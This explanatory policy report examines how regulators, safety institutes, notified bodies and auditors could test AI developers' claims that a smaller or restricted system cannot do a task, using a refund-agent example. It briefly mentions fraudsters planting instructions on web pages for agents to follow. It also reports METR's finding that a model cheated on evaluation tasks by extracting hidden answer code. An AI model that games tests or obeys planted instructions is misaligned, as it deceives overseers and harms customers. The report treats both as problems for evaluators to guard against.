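# Whether regulators and auditors can evaluate AI developers' infeasibility claims

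## What an infeasibility claim is and who could review it

An infeasibility claim is an AI developer's statement that a smaller or more restricted AI system cannot do a given task well enough. A restricted system is one with deliberate limits on its tools, permissions, network access or knowledge. Such claims would matter a great deal under a law requiring developers to use a safer system wherever one would do the job, because a developer could keep its more powerful system by arguing that the safer one falls short. A reviewer, meaning any outside body that assesses these claims, would then have to decide whether to believe the argument. The reviewer could be a regulator, a government testing institute, a product certifier or a private auditor.

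Suppose a developer sells a retailer an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using software tools) to settle customers' refund claims. The agent runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable available, which the developer trained itself. It has open internet access and can change customer accounts, so it can look up a parcel on the courier's website, pay the refund and correct the address that caused the problem. But a fraudster can plant instructions on a web page in the hope that the agent will follow them, and an agent that can edit accounts can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. The developer says that the alternative, a smaller model with no internet access and a cap on each refund, cannot do the job.

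### Three forms of the claim

"Cannot do the job" might mean that the alternative cannot do the task at all. This is the strongest form of the claim and the easiest to refute, since one working demonstration is enough. For example, a refund might depend on where the parcel is, which only the courier's website shows. If the courier can send the retailer a file of delivery records every night, the smaller system has the information it needs without going online. Confirming the claim is much harder. A reviewer who tries and fails to make the alternative work has shown only that one attempt failed, and a better engineer might have succeeded.

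More often the developer will mean that the alternative cannot do the task well enough. In an invented example, the frontier agent settles 95 of 100 claims correctly and the smaller system settles 91. Whether 91 is good enough depends on the performance margin, which is the furthest an alternative can fall below the current system and still be acceptable. The smaller system passes if the margin is five points but fails if it is two. The developer and the reviewer can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about the infeasibility claim. More testing will not resolve that disagreement, because someone has to choose the margin.

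Or the developer may mean that the alternative cannot do the task at acceptable cost. Refunds above the cap go to human staff, whose wages the retailer pays, and the smaller model may need months of further training. These costs can be real, but the evidence for them is in the accounts of companies that have an interest in avoiding them. Deciding whether a cost is acceptable also requires comparing it with the harm avoided, and much of that harm would fall on customers, who have no part in the argument.

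In practice, these forms overlap. If a system cannot settle one claim in ten, a person can usually settle those claims instead, so a performance problem becomes a labor cost. A developer that loses the argument on one form of infeasibility can therefore switch to another, so a reviewer should have the developer state in writing which form it is claiming before any testing begins.

The task description needs to be set at the same time. If the task is "settle every refund claim without human help", an alternative with a $200 cap fails by definition when a customer returns a $900 television. The same alternative could still succeed if the task is "settle refund claims and refer the difficult ones to staff".

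Another problem is that the alternative in the example changes the current agent's model, internet access and spending limit all at once, so its failure would not show that each restriction is infeasible. The frontier model might do the job very well without internet access, and that alone would remove one of the hazards.

### The origin in chemical engineering

The practice of making a company justify keeping a hazard comes from chemical engineering. Chemical engineers prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it, since a plant that holds no toxic acid cannot leak any. Where removal will not work, they turn to passive measures such as a containment wall, then to active ones such as alarms and automatic shut-offs, and then to procedures for staff. An alternatives analysis is a documented comparison of a hazardous option with safer ones, giving reasons for any that the company rejects.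 Some safety rules require one. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes a 2024 US rule under which refineries and chemical plants must carry out an alternatives analysis at least every five years. The Environmental Protection Agency now proposes to limit that requirement to newly built processes. In the refund case, cutting off the internet removes the hazard of planted instructions. A filter that scans web pages for such instructions is an active safeguard, and a rule that staff read a sample of the agent's logs is a procedural one. A developer that offers the filter and the log review instead of cutting off the internet is making an infeasibility claim, whether or not it uses the term.

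### Four kinds of reviewer

A regulator has the firmest legal standing. In the EU, the main regulator for advanced AI is the European Commission's AI Office. It oversees general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks and include frontier models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, also gives the AI Office exclusive competence over many systems built on such models, provided that the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system. The exceptions include AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the start of this competence to 2 August 2026.

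Under this test, the AI Office supervises the refund agent because the agent's developer also trained the model. If the developer had licensed another company's model, a national market surveillance authority (a body that polices products already on sale) would supervise the agent, and the AI Office would still supervise the model. Within its remit, the AI Office can open investigations, order access to a system and impose fines, including fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to requests for information. It could therefore fine a company for a false infeasibility claim in such a reply, although nobody wrote that power with infeasibility claims in mind.

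Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, and most have no power to compel developers. The best-known is the UK AI Security Institute. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the AI Office as of March 2025. The British institute had evaluated 16 models, but it neither supervised the application of rules nor investigated breaches of them. The AI Office had both functions but had not yet carried out a technical evaluation. If a safety institute found that the smaller refund system worked well, its finding would be expert advice, and some other authority would have to act on it.

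A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state designates to assess whether certain products meet EU law before they are sold. Many are commercial testing and certification firms. Under the main AI Act procedure that involves them, they examine the developer's technical documentation and its quality management system (its internal processes for keeping a product up to standard). Where the law requires their assessment, they can keep a product off the market by refusing a certificate. But they assess whether the product meets the Act's requirements, not whether the customer could have managed with a different one.

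Third-party auditors are private or non-profit organisations, independent of the developer, that check its systems or statements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for a profession of such auditors, with deep and secure access to non-public information, who would, among other things, verify companies' safety and security claims. At present, they report, developers grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and judge that the best current work reaches the lowest. Only the highest level would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

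An auditor working under a private contract has no authority to reject an infeasibility claim. The amended AI Act offers one way around this by allowing the AI Office to appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor the systems under its competence. An appointed auditor would analyze the claim, and the AI Office would have the legal authority to act on that analysis.

All four kinds of reviewer mostly examine existing systems. An infeasibility claim is about a system that the developer has chosen not to sell and may never have built, so someone may have to build it, or a decent approximation, before reviewers can examine it.

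### Which systems go to a notified body

The AI Act requires outside assessment before sale for only a fairly small group of systems. Only systems that the Act classes as high-risk need a conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements, and many developers can do this check themselves. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the rules for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Union's July amendments replaced the paragraph on regulated products.

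| Kind of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification or emotion recognition (Annex III, point 1) | The developer or a notified body, at the developer's choice, if the developer has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other sensitive uses, such as education, employment and law enforcement (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The developer itself |
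| AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever that product law names, often a notified body; self-assessment is open only where that law allows it and harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the AI requirements |
| General-purpose models | No notified body; the AI Office supervises the developer |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. They are running late, which is one reason the European Union gives for postponing the high-risk duties. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. If the standards and the fallback specifications are still missing in December 2027, every developer of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

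The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the uses in points 2 to 8. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have adequate capacity and resources, so it can lawfully leave developers to assess themselves because there are too few reviewers.

The refund agent appears to fall outside all of this. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight sensitive areas. The closest is access to essential private services and to public services and benefits. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance concern people's eligibility for public assistance, and a refund on a television is hard to fit under that heading. If the agent is not high-risk, its developer does not need a conformity assessment, and no notified body will review it.

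### Whether the law already requires an alternatives analysis

The closest duty in the AI Act is in its article on risk management. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers of high-risk systems must eliminate or reduce the risks they have identified "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". Mitigation and control measures then address the remaining risks. Chemical engineers follow the same order, removing hazards first and adding safeguards after. The phrase "technically feasible" also leaves room for an infeasibility claim, because a developer could answer that no design without internet access is feasible.

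This duty still falls short of an alternatives analysis. It concerns the design of the system the developer has decided to sell, and does not require the developer to compare that system with a smaller one or explain why it rejected the smaller one. An earlier draft would have set a stricter test by requiring developers to reduce risks as far as possible. The wording also leaves the third form of the claim in doubt, since "technically feasible" does not obviously cover a design that works but costs too much. For most of the sensitive uses, the developer carries out the assessment, so it would be the first to judge its own claim.

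For AI in the EU, asking who could check an infeasibility claim means asking how reviewers would cope with a duty that the AI Act does not yet impose. The evidence therefore has to come from what reviewers of AI systems manage to do now for other purposes, and from what happened in fields where companies already had to defend rejecting a safer option.

### What a reviewer would need

A reviewer could accept or reject the developer's claim with good reason only if five conditions held together.

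1. **A sound test.** The alternative's failure has to be evidence about the alternative. If the developer gave the smaller model a careless prompt and no delivery records, its failure proves very little.
2. **Access.** The reviewer needs both systems, a fair sample of real refund claims, and the records of whatever the developer tried before it concluded that the alternative would not do.
3. **Expertise and money.** Getting a model's best performance on a task, through prompts, tools, further training and computing time, is skilled work called elicitation. A reviewer that cannot afford it has to rely on the developer's own attempt.
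4. **Independence.** A reviewer that stands to lose its next contract by finding that the smaller system works has a reason not to look very hard.
5. **Authority to reject the claim under a stated standard.** Someone must fix the performance margin and the acceptable cost beforehand, and must also decide who wins when the tests are inconclusive, which will be often, given how hard it is to prove that nobody could make a system work. The reviewer, or a body that acts on its findings, then needs the legal power to say no.

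The fifth condition is only half met for the refund agent today. The AI Office can investigate the developer and fine it for a misleading answer, but no rule sets how much worse the smaller system may be than the current one and still count as good enough.

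## How to test a claim that a smaller or restricted system cannot do a task

A failed test of a smaller system is easy to misread because the system may succeed after training. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes a scheduling system for home-care agencies that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano to decide which caregivers to contact about each open shift. Wang tried to replace that model with Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. As downloaded, Qwen3-8B gave no usable answer in 23% of cases. After Wang trained it on 11,621 of the system's past decisions, every answer was usable, and its accuracy, measured against a professional scheduler's blind judgments, rose from 70.5% to 88.8%. GPT-5.4-nano scored 86.6%.

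A reviewer who stopped after the first attempt would probably have upheld a false claim. This isn't certain, because one scheduler did all the judging, the test replayed old cases, and GPT-5.4-nano is not among OpenAI's largest models. The trained model also approved more of the caregivers whom the scheduler would have rejected.

Even after many failures, a reviewer can establish only that a competent team with a stated budget had not built a working alternative by a certain date. That finding is still quite useful if the team was skilled and the budget was large, so the test report has to record the team's skill and budget.

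### Who gains from a weak test

Much of the experience with elicitation comes from testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks. In these tests, the developer wants its model to score low, because a low score means fewer restrictions. Weak elicitation makes the model look safer than it is, so evaluators try to get the best performance they can from it.

A developer making an infeasibility claim would like the alternative to score low and its current system to score high, and weak elicitation of the alternative makes the claim look true. A developer that has spent a year adjusting prompts and tools for its frontier model may spend an afternoon on the smaller one, using the same prompts, and report the result in good faith. A reviewer should ask how many hours and how much money the developer spent on eliciting each system's performance.

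The two kinds of test also differ in which methods count. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities can use any method that a determined criminal might use, but one testing the alternative to the refund agent can count only methods that the retailer could afford to run every day.

### Fixing the task and the margin

The reviewer first needs a written definition of success. A single success rate is not enough for the refund agent, because paying a fraudster and refusing an honest customer are different mistakes. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a home-automation system. Some requests named devices that the building did not have, so the right response was to do nothing. The smallest model did nothing in response to every request to control a device, so it scored perfectly on the 39 impossible requests and zero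 on the real ones. Another small model tried to operate something in 87.2% of the impossible cases. A refund agent that refuses everyone would also never pay a fraudster, so the reviewer should set a separate limit for each kind of mistake.

The parties then have to agree on the performance margin before they see any results, because afterwards each side would know which margin favors it. In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) registered a 10-point margin before comparing small open models with GPT-5. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) instead required each small model to do at least as well as cheap conventional software, such as a keyword search, that a company could use in place of the model.

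Whether the bar is relative or absolute can determine the outcome. Suppose the frontier agent settles 99% of refund claims correctly, the alternative settles 92%, and the human staff who used to do the work settled 85%. The alternative fails if it must come within 6 points of the frontier agent, but it does better than the staff did. Testing cannot establish which comparison is right. The online lender Upstart and the auditor of its credit model had a similar disagreement.

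### Drawing the cases

The test cases should be a random sample of the claims the agent receives. If the developer picks them, it can include, perhaps unintentionally, so many lost parcels that live access to the courier's website looks indispensable. The sample should include more of the rare but expensive claims than chance would give, and the reviewer can correct for this by weighting the results.

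Some cases have to be held out for the final test. An engineer who adjusts the alternative on the same cases that later decide its score will get a better result than the retailer would get in practice. Wang handled this by splitting the data by batch, so that decisions about the same shift could not appear in both the tuning data and the test data.

The reviewer also needs separate results for each type of claim. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the best small model matched GPT-5 on their benchmark overall, but on the long planning tasks GPT-5 succeeded 10.2% of the time and the small model never succeeded. An average would be of little use to a retailer whose most valuable claims are the complicated ones.

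### Choosing the alternatives

The refund alternative combines three restrictions, so a fair test would try them separately as well as together. For example, it could include the frontier model without internet access and the smaller model with it.

A candidate can also combine several models, or a model and ordinary software. Kasnesis and colleagues ran 46 requests through a live home-automation system, and a person judged the results. When a hosted frontier model did everything, 40 requests succeeded. When it did only the planning and code writing, and local models did the rest, 39 succeeded at 28% of the cost. With local models alone, 36 succeeded. Splitting the work similarly might make the refund agent safer, because the part that reads web pages would not need the ability to make payments.

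Hu and Ramachandran combined a small model with a keyword search to find the relevant entries in a long record of past conversations. Working alone, a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size) put 35.0% of the relevant entries in its top five. When a keyword search first cut the record to 20 entries, the same model reached 48.6%, which was better than the search alone. The result still fell short of Hu and Ramachandran's standard, which required the lower end of the confidence interval to be above a set threshold.

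If a reviewer tests many candidate systems on the same cases, say twenty, one may pass by luck. The reviewer should therefore use new cases to retest any system that passes.

### Eliciting each candidate fully

**Prompting** is the easiest improvement to make and sometimes a large one. An early version of the system that Wang describes approved only 2 of 49 caregivers because it treated mild preferences as strict requirements. A one-line change to the prompt raised that to 40. Only rewording a prompt seems to help much less. Hu and Ramachandran tried three paraphrases of every prompt, and none of their 112 combinations of task, model and wording met the required standard.

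Adjusting how sure a model must be before it acts can improve its results. When an 8-billion-parameter model had to decide which computer commands were safe to run without human approval, it wrongly approved 46.3% of the unsafe ones. A stricter cut-off reduced this to 19.8%, close to the limit of 16.7%, and required no training. A reviewer who looked only at the original figure would have concluded that the model could not tell safe commands from dangerous ones, when it mostly could.

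**Tools** include the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, and one very large open model, GLM-5.2, with four harnesses on the same 100 tasks. Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1% with one harness and 25.0% with another. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B ranged from 18 to 37 points, and was widest with the harness that suited GLM-5.2 best and Tmax-9B worst. A developer could therefore run both systems on the same harness and still have a badly biased test. Each system should use the harness that suits it.

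Access to more powerful tools can help even more. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen-3.6-27B succeeded at 31.9% of office tasks in business software when it could only choose from ready-made tools, and at 54.5% when it could type commands into a terminal. But a terminal lets an agent do almost anything on the machine, so a developer that makes a smaller model work by giving it a terminal may have removed one hazard and added another. A reviewer would have to decide whether the result is still the safer option.

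**Fine-tuning**, or further training on examples of the task, produced the largest gain in Wang's case. Suvarna and colleagues' results also show a gain from further training. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B that another team trained further for this kind of work, scored 55.1%, against 42.0% for the original model of the same size. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), by a team at Amazon Web Services, reports that a fine-tuned model with only 350 million parameters passed 77.55% of the tests in a tool-use benchmark, against 26.00% for ChatGPT. However, the ChatGPT baseline is old and nobody fine-tuned it for the benchmark, and such uneven elicitation can favor the small system as easily as the large one.

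Fine-tuning depends on good examples. Wang could use thousands of real decisions because the system had stored them. An outside reviewer of the refund agent would have to get similar records from the developer or the retailer.

**Computing time** lets a model work longer or make several attempts. Evaluators usually cap it by limiting tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that tests with a low cap can seriously understate what a system can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, estimates how long a cybersecurity task can take a skilled person before a model's chance of completing it drops below 80%. For the best current models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

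The effect of extra computing varies a great deal by task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluators' typical token budgets with much larger ones. The extra tokens added about 12 points on average on a set of hard mathematics problems and on an exam of expert knowledge. They added 1.3 points or less on two software benchmarks, where typical budgets are already large, and almost nothing on medical conversations. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. The refund agent can check a parcel number against the delivery records but has no way to check whether a customer is lying, so extra computing would probably help it more with verifying parcel numbers than with detecting lies.

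Repeated attempts can make a small model look better than it would be in use. In Suvarna and colleagues' tests, Tmax-9B solved 55.1% of tasks with one attempt and 84.0% at least once in 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 rose from 72.8% to 92.0%, so the gap between the models shrank from 17.7 points to 8.0. But a retailer needs one decision per claim and has no answer key for picking out a correct attempt. When Qwen3.5-9B had to choose the best of its own 32 attempts, it scored 54.2%, which is the fair figure for an infeasibility test. It scored 42.0% with a single attempt and would have scored 85.0% with a perfect choice.

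Giving both systems a large budget could also widen the gap, since AISI found that newer frontier models gain more from extra compute than older ones do. Equal spending may be fairer than equal tokens, because a small model can make several attempts for the price of one attempt by a frontier model.

The reviewer can never be certain that elicitation is complete, but can reasonably stop when further work no longer raises the alternative's score. AISI is trying to define minimum budgets by checking whether more computing still allows a model to solve harder tasks. A reviewer could do the same with engineering effort by plotting the alternative's score after each round of work. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the test has not supported the claim that the alternative cannot do the job. Such testing can cost a lot, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget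 tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

### Scoring the results

The people who score the results should not know which system produced which answer. Blind scoring protects against graders who expect the frontier model to be better, but not against a bad scoring rule. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's simplest group of tasks, the small model beat GPT-5 by 20 points, and all of GPT-5's failures came from one task. GPT-5 had summarized an incident in technical terms that did not match the keywords the automatic grader searched for. Karmakar and Chatterjee count these as real failures because smaller models passed the same check, but a retailer might well have accepted the summaries.

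Cheating causes larger distortions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

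| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Cheating could easily distort an infeasibility test too. Suppose that the test files for the refund agent include a column, left in by mistake, showing how staff settled each claim. An agent with broad access to the retailer's systems might find that column, while a restricted one could not. The restricted system would then score lower because it could not cheat, and the developer would seem to have shown that the broad access was necessary. The reviewer should read the logs of successful runs as well as failed ones, and decide beforehand how to score cheating.

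Past decisions are also an unreliable standard for judging an alternative system. When Wang reran GPT-5.4-nano on a sample of cases it had already decided, it repeated its original decision only 72.7% of the time. An alternative that disagreed with the old refund decisions might be right, so people have to judge at least a sample of the claims themselves.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Suppose that the reviewer tests both refund systems on 300 claims and has set a margin of 6 points. The current agent settles 92% correctly and the alternative settles 88%. (These figures are invented.) The gap is 4 points, so the alternative appears to pass. But a different set of 300 claims would have produced a somewhat different gap, and the standard error estimates how much it would typically vary:

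√(0.92 × 0.08 / 300 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 300) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, from about -0.8 to 8.8 points. The alternative could therefore be slightly better than the current agent or almost nine points worse. Because a 6-point margin lies inside that range, the test cannot show whether the true gap is larger or smaller than 6 points.

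With 3,000 claims and the same success rates, the interval runs from about 2.5 to 5.5 points. All of it lies below 6, and the alternative passes. The verdict still depends on the margin:

| Claims tested | 95% interval for the gap | 2-point margin | 6-point margin | 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | -0.8 to 8.8 points | Undecided | Undecided | Alternative passes |
| 3,000 | 2.5 to 5.5 points | Alternative fails | Alternative passes | Alternative passes |

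This calculation treats the two systems' results as independent. Running both systems on the same claims usually narrows the interval, because they tend to fail on the same ones, but the smaller test would still be inadequate here. Even if the alternative failed on exactly the claims that the current agent failed on, plus 12 more, the interval would run from about 1.8 to 6.2 points.

A benchmark can have enough results to compare two systems overall but too few to compare them on one type of task. Karmakar and Chatterjee had 270 pairs of results for their whole benchmark, enough to show that a small model was within 10 points of GPT-5. For tasks that required two tools in sequence, they had only 45 pairs. GPT-5 led by 8.9 points on those tasks, but the uncertainty interval ran from a 24.4-point lead for GPT-5 to a 6.7-point lead for the small model, so they rightly declined to call the two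 equal.

A reviewer should be especially careful with a finding of "no significant difference", which may mean only that the test was small. In the home-automation study, the best all-round local model handled 110 of 116 device-control requests correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5, a hosted model from Anthropic, handled 115. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Sonnet was correct on all five requests where the two models differed, and Kasnesis and colleagues concluded that they had too few cases to detect a real gap.

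When a test is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. After 300 claims, the developer has not shown that the alternative falls short, and the reviewer has not shown that it is good enough. The infeasibility claim would be rejected if the developer had to prove it, but would stand if the reviewer had to disprove it. Putting the burden on the reviewer would therefore give the developer a reason to keep the test small, since a smaller test is more likely to be inconclusive.

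### What tests of small models have found

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), researchers at the chip maker Nvidia, make the best-known case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They argue that most of the calls an agent makes to its model are narrow and repetitive, so a small specialized model could handle them. Based on what three open-source agents do, they estimated that small models could take over about 60%, 40% and 70% of the agents' calls. They did not replace any of the models and measure the results.

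Later tests support part of the argument. Kasnesis and colleagues found no significant difference between their best all-round local model and either of two hosted models on four of five kinds of call, including sorting requests and planning. The fifth was writing code, where the local model succeeded in 40 of 50 cases and Sonnet 5 in all 50. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) tests an even smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, that answers short, tightly defined questions inside a larger program. This model gave the same answer as a 9-billion-parameter model 91.6% of the time, while the larger model matched its own answers only 97.0% of the time.

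Small models do much worse on long and open-ended work. Suvarna and colleagues report that the best frontier systems complete 87.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding set of command-line jobs, while the strongest small models complete 28.8%. On the long tasks in *AgencyBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 56.5% and the best open model scored 38.6%, though that open model was also large.

Hu and Ramachandran's results are the most awkward for Belcak and colleagues because they concern the kind of narrow task that small models are supposed to handle. They tested four model sizes on four such tasks, and none of the 16 combinations met the required standard. But they deliberately used the models as downloaded, without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, also failed in Wang's first attempt but did well after training. Hu and Ramachandran's results are therefore good evidence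 against using a small model without further work, but much weaker evidence that small models cannot do these tasks.

For the refund agent, this evidence should make a reviewer skeptical of a claim that no small model can sort refund requests, look up orders or apply a returns policy. A claim that no small model can trace a delivery fault through several companies' systems would be easier to believe. The developer's statement that "the smaller system cannot do the job" may be true of only one or two steps, in which case only those steps need the frontier model.

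### How long a result lasts

A claim that is true when a developer makes it can become false within a few months. Belcak and colleagues cite a family of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters that matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. AISI has estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks frontier models can handle doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. Small models may not improve at that rate, but a new open model or a better training method could overturn a finding of infeasibility at any time. The five-year interval in the US chemical safety rule would be far too long for reviewing such findings.

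Each finding should therefore include its date, a list of the models tested and an early expiry date. The reviewer should also save the test cases and keep them hidden from the developer, so that repeating the test takes much less work than designing it did.

The current system will also improve. If the margin is always relative to the developer's latest model, the alternative may never catch up, even after it outperforms the system the retailer was happy with a year earlier. A fixed standard for the task avoids this. If settling 88% of refund claims correctly was good enough in January, it is still good enough in June, even if the frontier model has reached 97%.

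## What developers know that reviewers do not

A reviewer who spends months testing a smaller refund system may be repeating work that the developer finished a year earlier. This is an information asymmetry, a situation in which one party knows facts relevant to a decision that the other party cannot readily observe. The developer of the refund agent could know five things that would settle much of the argument:

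- Whether it has already tried a smaller or more restricted system, and how well the best version did.
- How hard it tried, which determines how much a low score proves.
- What customers ask for. If only 3% of refunds depend on a live courier page, the other 97% are no argument for internet access.
- What each option costs. Outsiders see the list price of the frontier model, but the developer knows what the computing costs and what further training of a small model would cost.
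- What it plans to release. A claim can be true on the day the developer files it, even if the developer expects to launch a small model two months later that will do the job.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see much of this material, including training processes and how a company divides its computing power. The computing records would be especially useful, because they could show how little computing power the developer had used on the alternative.

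### Facts that the developer never looked for

A developer may also say truthfully that it knows of no smaller system that can do the job, because it never tried to build one. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes the same behavior among companies facing pollution and workplace safety rules. When a regulator asks what a proposed rule would cost, a company's analyst may quote the price of off-the-shelf equipment. Clever engineering might cut that cost substantially, but few companies want to pay engineers to comply with a rule that may never take effect. The resulting estimate is too high, even though the analyst gave it honestly.

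A regulator with the power to demand documents can get the results of a trial that a developer kept quiet about, but that power does not help if the developer never ran the trial. Penalties for lying can even discourage developers from running trials. A developer that tests a smaller model and finds that it works must then either switch or lie, while one that never runs the test can keep claiming infeasibility in good faith. A rule on infeasibility claims would therefore have to require developers to search for alternatives, set a minimum level of effort for the search, and treat a claim made without such a search as unsupported.

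Developers can also mislead a reviewer using only true facts. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by Moritz von Knebel from the Canadian AI institute Mila, uses the term "information capture" for two such tactics: sharing only selected evidence and overwhelming the regulator with complex material. A developer that ran eight trials of smaller models, one of them successful, could send the reviewer only the seven failures. It could also send all eight within 40,000 pages of logs, where the successful trial would be hard to find.

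### Paying for the truth about costs

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) consider a monopoly whose costs the regulator cannot see. The regulator sets the company's price and any subsidy based on the costs the company reports. They derive the policy that is best on average for consumers and the company together, provided that the company never makes a loss and never gains by misreporting.

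"Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs" shows that a regulator can get honest cost reports without seeing the company's books, by choosing the right prices and subsidies. But the regulator must let a low-cost company earn at least as much by reporting its costs truthfully as it could by claiming they were high.

Suppose a regulator offers to compensate the developer for moving 100 retailers to the smaller refund system. The move costs either $2 million or $5 million (all figures here are invented), and only the developer knows which. If the regulator pays whatever the developer reports, a developer with costs of $2 million will report $5 million and keep the extra $3 million.

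The regulator can reduce that temptation by offering worse terms to any developer that reports the high cost. A developer that reports $5 million moves only 50 retailers and receives $2.5 million, which just covers its costs if the report is true. A low-cost developer that lied would spend $1 million moving 50 retailers and keep $1.5 million. If the regulator instead pays it $3.5 million to report the low cost and complete the full move, it also keeps $1.5 million, so it gains nothing by lying. The regulator pays this developer $1.5 million less than if it paid everyone $5 million. But if the developer's costs really are high, 50 retailers keep the riskier system.

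The same reasoning suggests that a successful infeasibility claim should impose some burden on the developer. If acceptance lets the developer carry on as before, any developer that prefers its current system has a reason to file. Suppose instead that acceptance brings extra monitoring and a limit on customer numbers, which together cost the developer $4 million. A developer that could switch systems for $2 million would rather do so, while one that would lose $20 million by switching would accept the conditions.

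AI regulators usually can't offer subsidies. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) reworks the problem for a regulator that cannot make payments. Under certain conditions, the best policy is a price cap. When those conditions fail, it can be best to set a limit that drives some high-cost companies out of the market. A rough equivalent for AI would be a flat rule that no agent with open internet access may change customer accounts, whatever its developer says about feasibility. Nobody would need to review infeasibility claims under such a rule, but it would shut out developers whose claims were true.

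### Checking only the companies that ask for relief

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) assumes instead that an outsider can find out the truth but has to pay for it. In one version of the model, an investor finances a project, and only the company running it sees how much it earned. The two agree beforehand when an audit will take place and what the company will pay in each case.

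Without an audit, the payment has to be a fixed sum, because if it varied with reported earnings, the company would always report whatever led to the smallest payment. An audited company must pay less than that sum, even counting the cost of the audit, or it would never admit to a bad year. Townsend's central result is that under the best contract of this kind, the lender audits the company only when earnings fall below a cut-off. An ordinary loan works roughly this way. If the company owes $6 million and pays it, the lender doesn't need to inspect the accounts, but if the company says it earned only $4 million, the lender investigates.

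For infeasibility claims, this means the reviewer can mostly ignore developers that adopt the safer system and spend its budget on checking those that say they cannot. If developers pay for the review, the fee must be low enough that a developer with a genuine claim still gains by filing it.

Townsend then shows that random audits can do better than auditing every bad report. The possibility of an audit can be enough to keep a company honest, and each audit avoided saves money. He also suggests that audits could become extremely rare if lying could be punished severely enough. But he assumes that an audit always uncovers the truth, and an audit of an infeasibility claim often would not.

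### How much detection is enough to deter a false claim

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let G be what a false claim earns the developer if nobody detects it. If the reviewer does detect it, the developer loses G and pays a penalty, F. Let p be the probability that the reviewer audits the claim, and d the probability that an audit of a false claim detects it. The probability of getting caught is p × d, or pd, so the developer's expected profit from lying is:

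(1 − pd) × G − pd × F

This is above zero, and lying pays, whenever:

pd < G / (G + F)

Suppose that keeping the frontier refund agent is worth $20 million to the developer and the penalty for a false claim is $50 million. To deter the developer, the chance of catching a false claim must be at least 20/70, or about 29%. A reviewer who audits half of all claims therefore needs at least a 57% chance of detecting a false claim when auditing it. A reviewer who detects only 20% of the false claims they audit cannot deter the developer even by auditing every claim, because the developer still expects to make $6 million by lying.

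A larger penalty can make up for weak detection, but it has to grow very quickly. With G still at $20 million, these are the penalties at which a false claim stops being profitable:

| Chance that an audit detects a false claim | 10% of claims audited | 50% audited | All audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $980 million | $180 million | $80 million |
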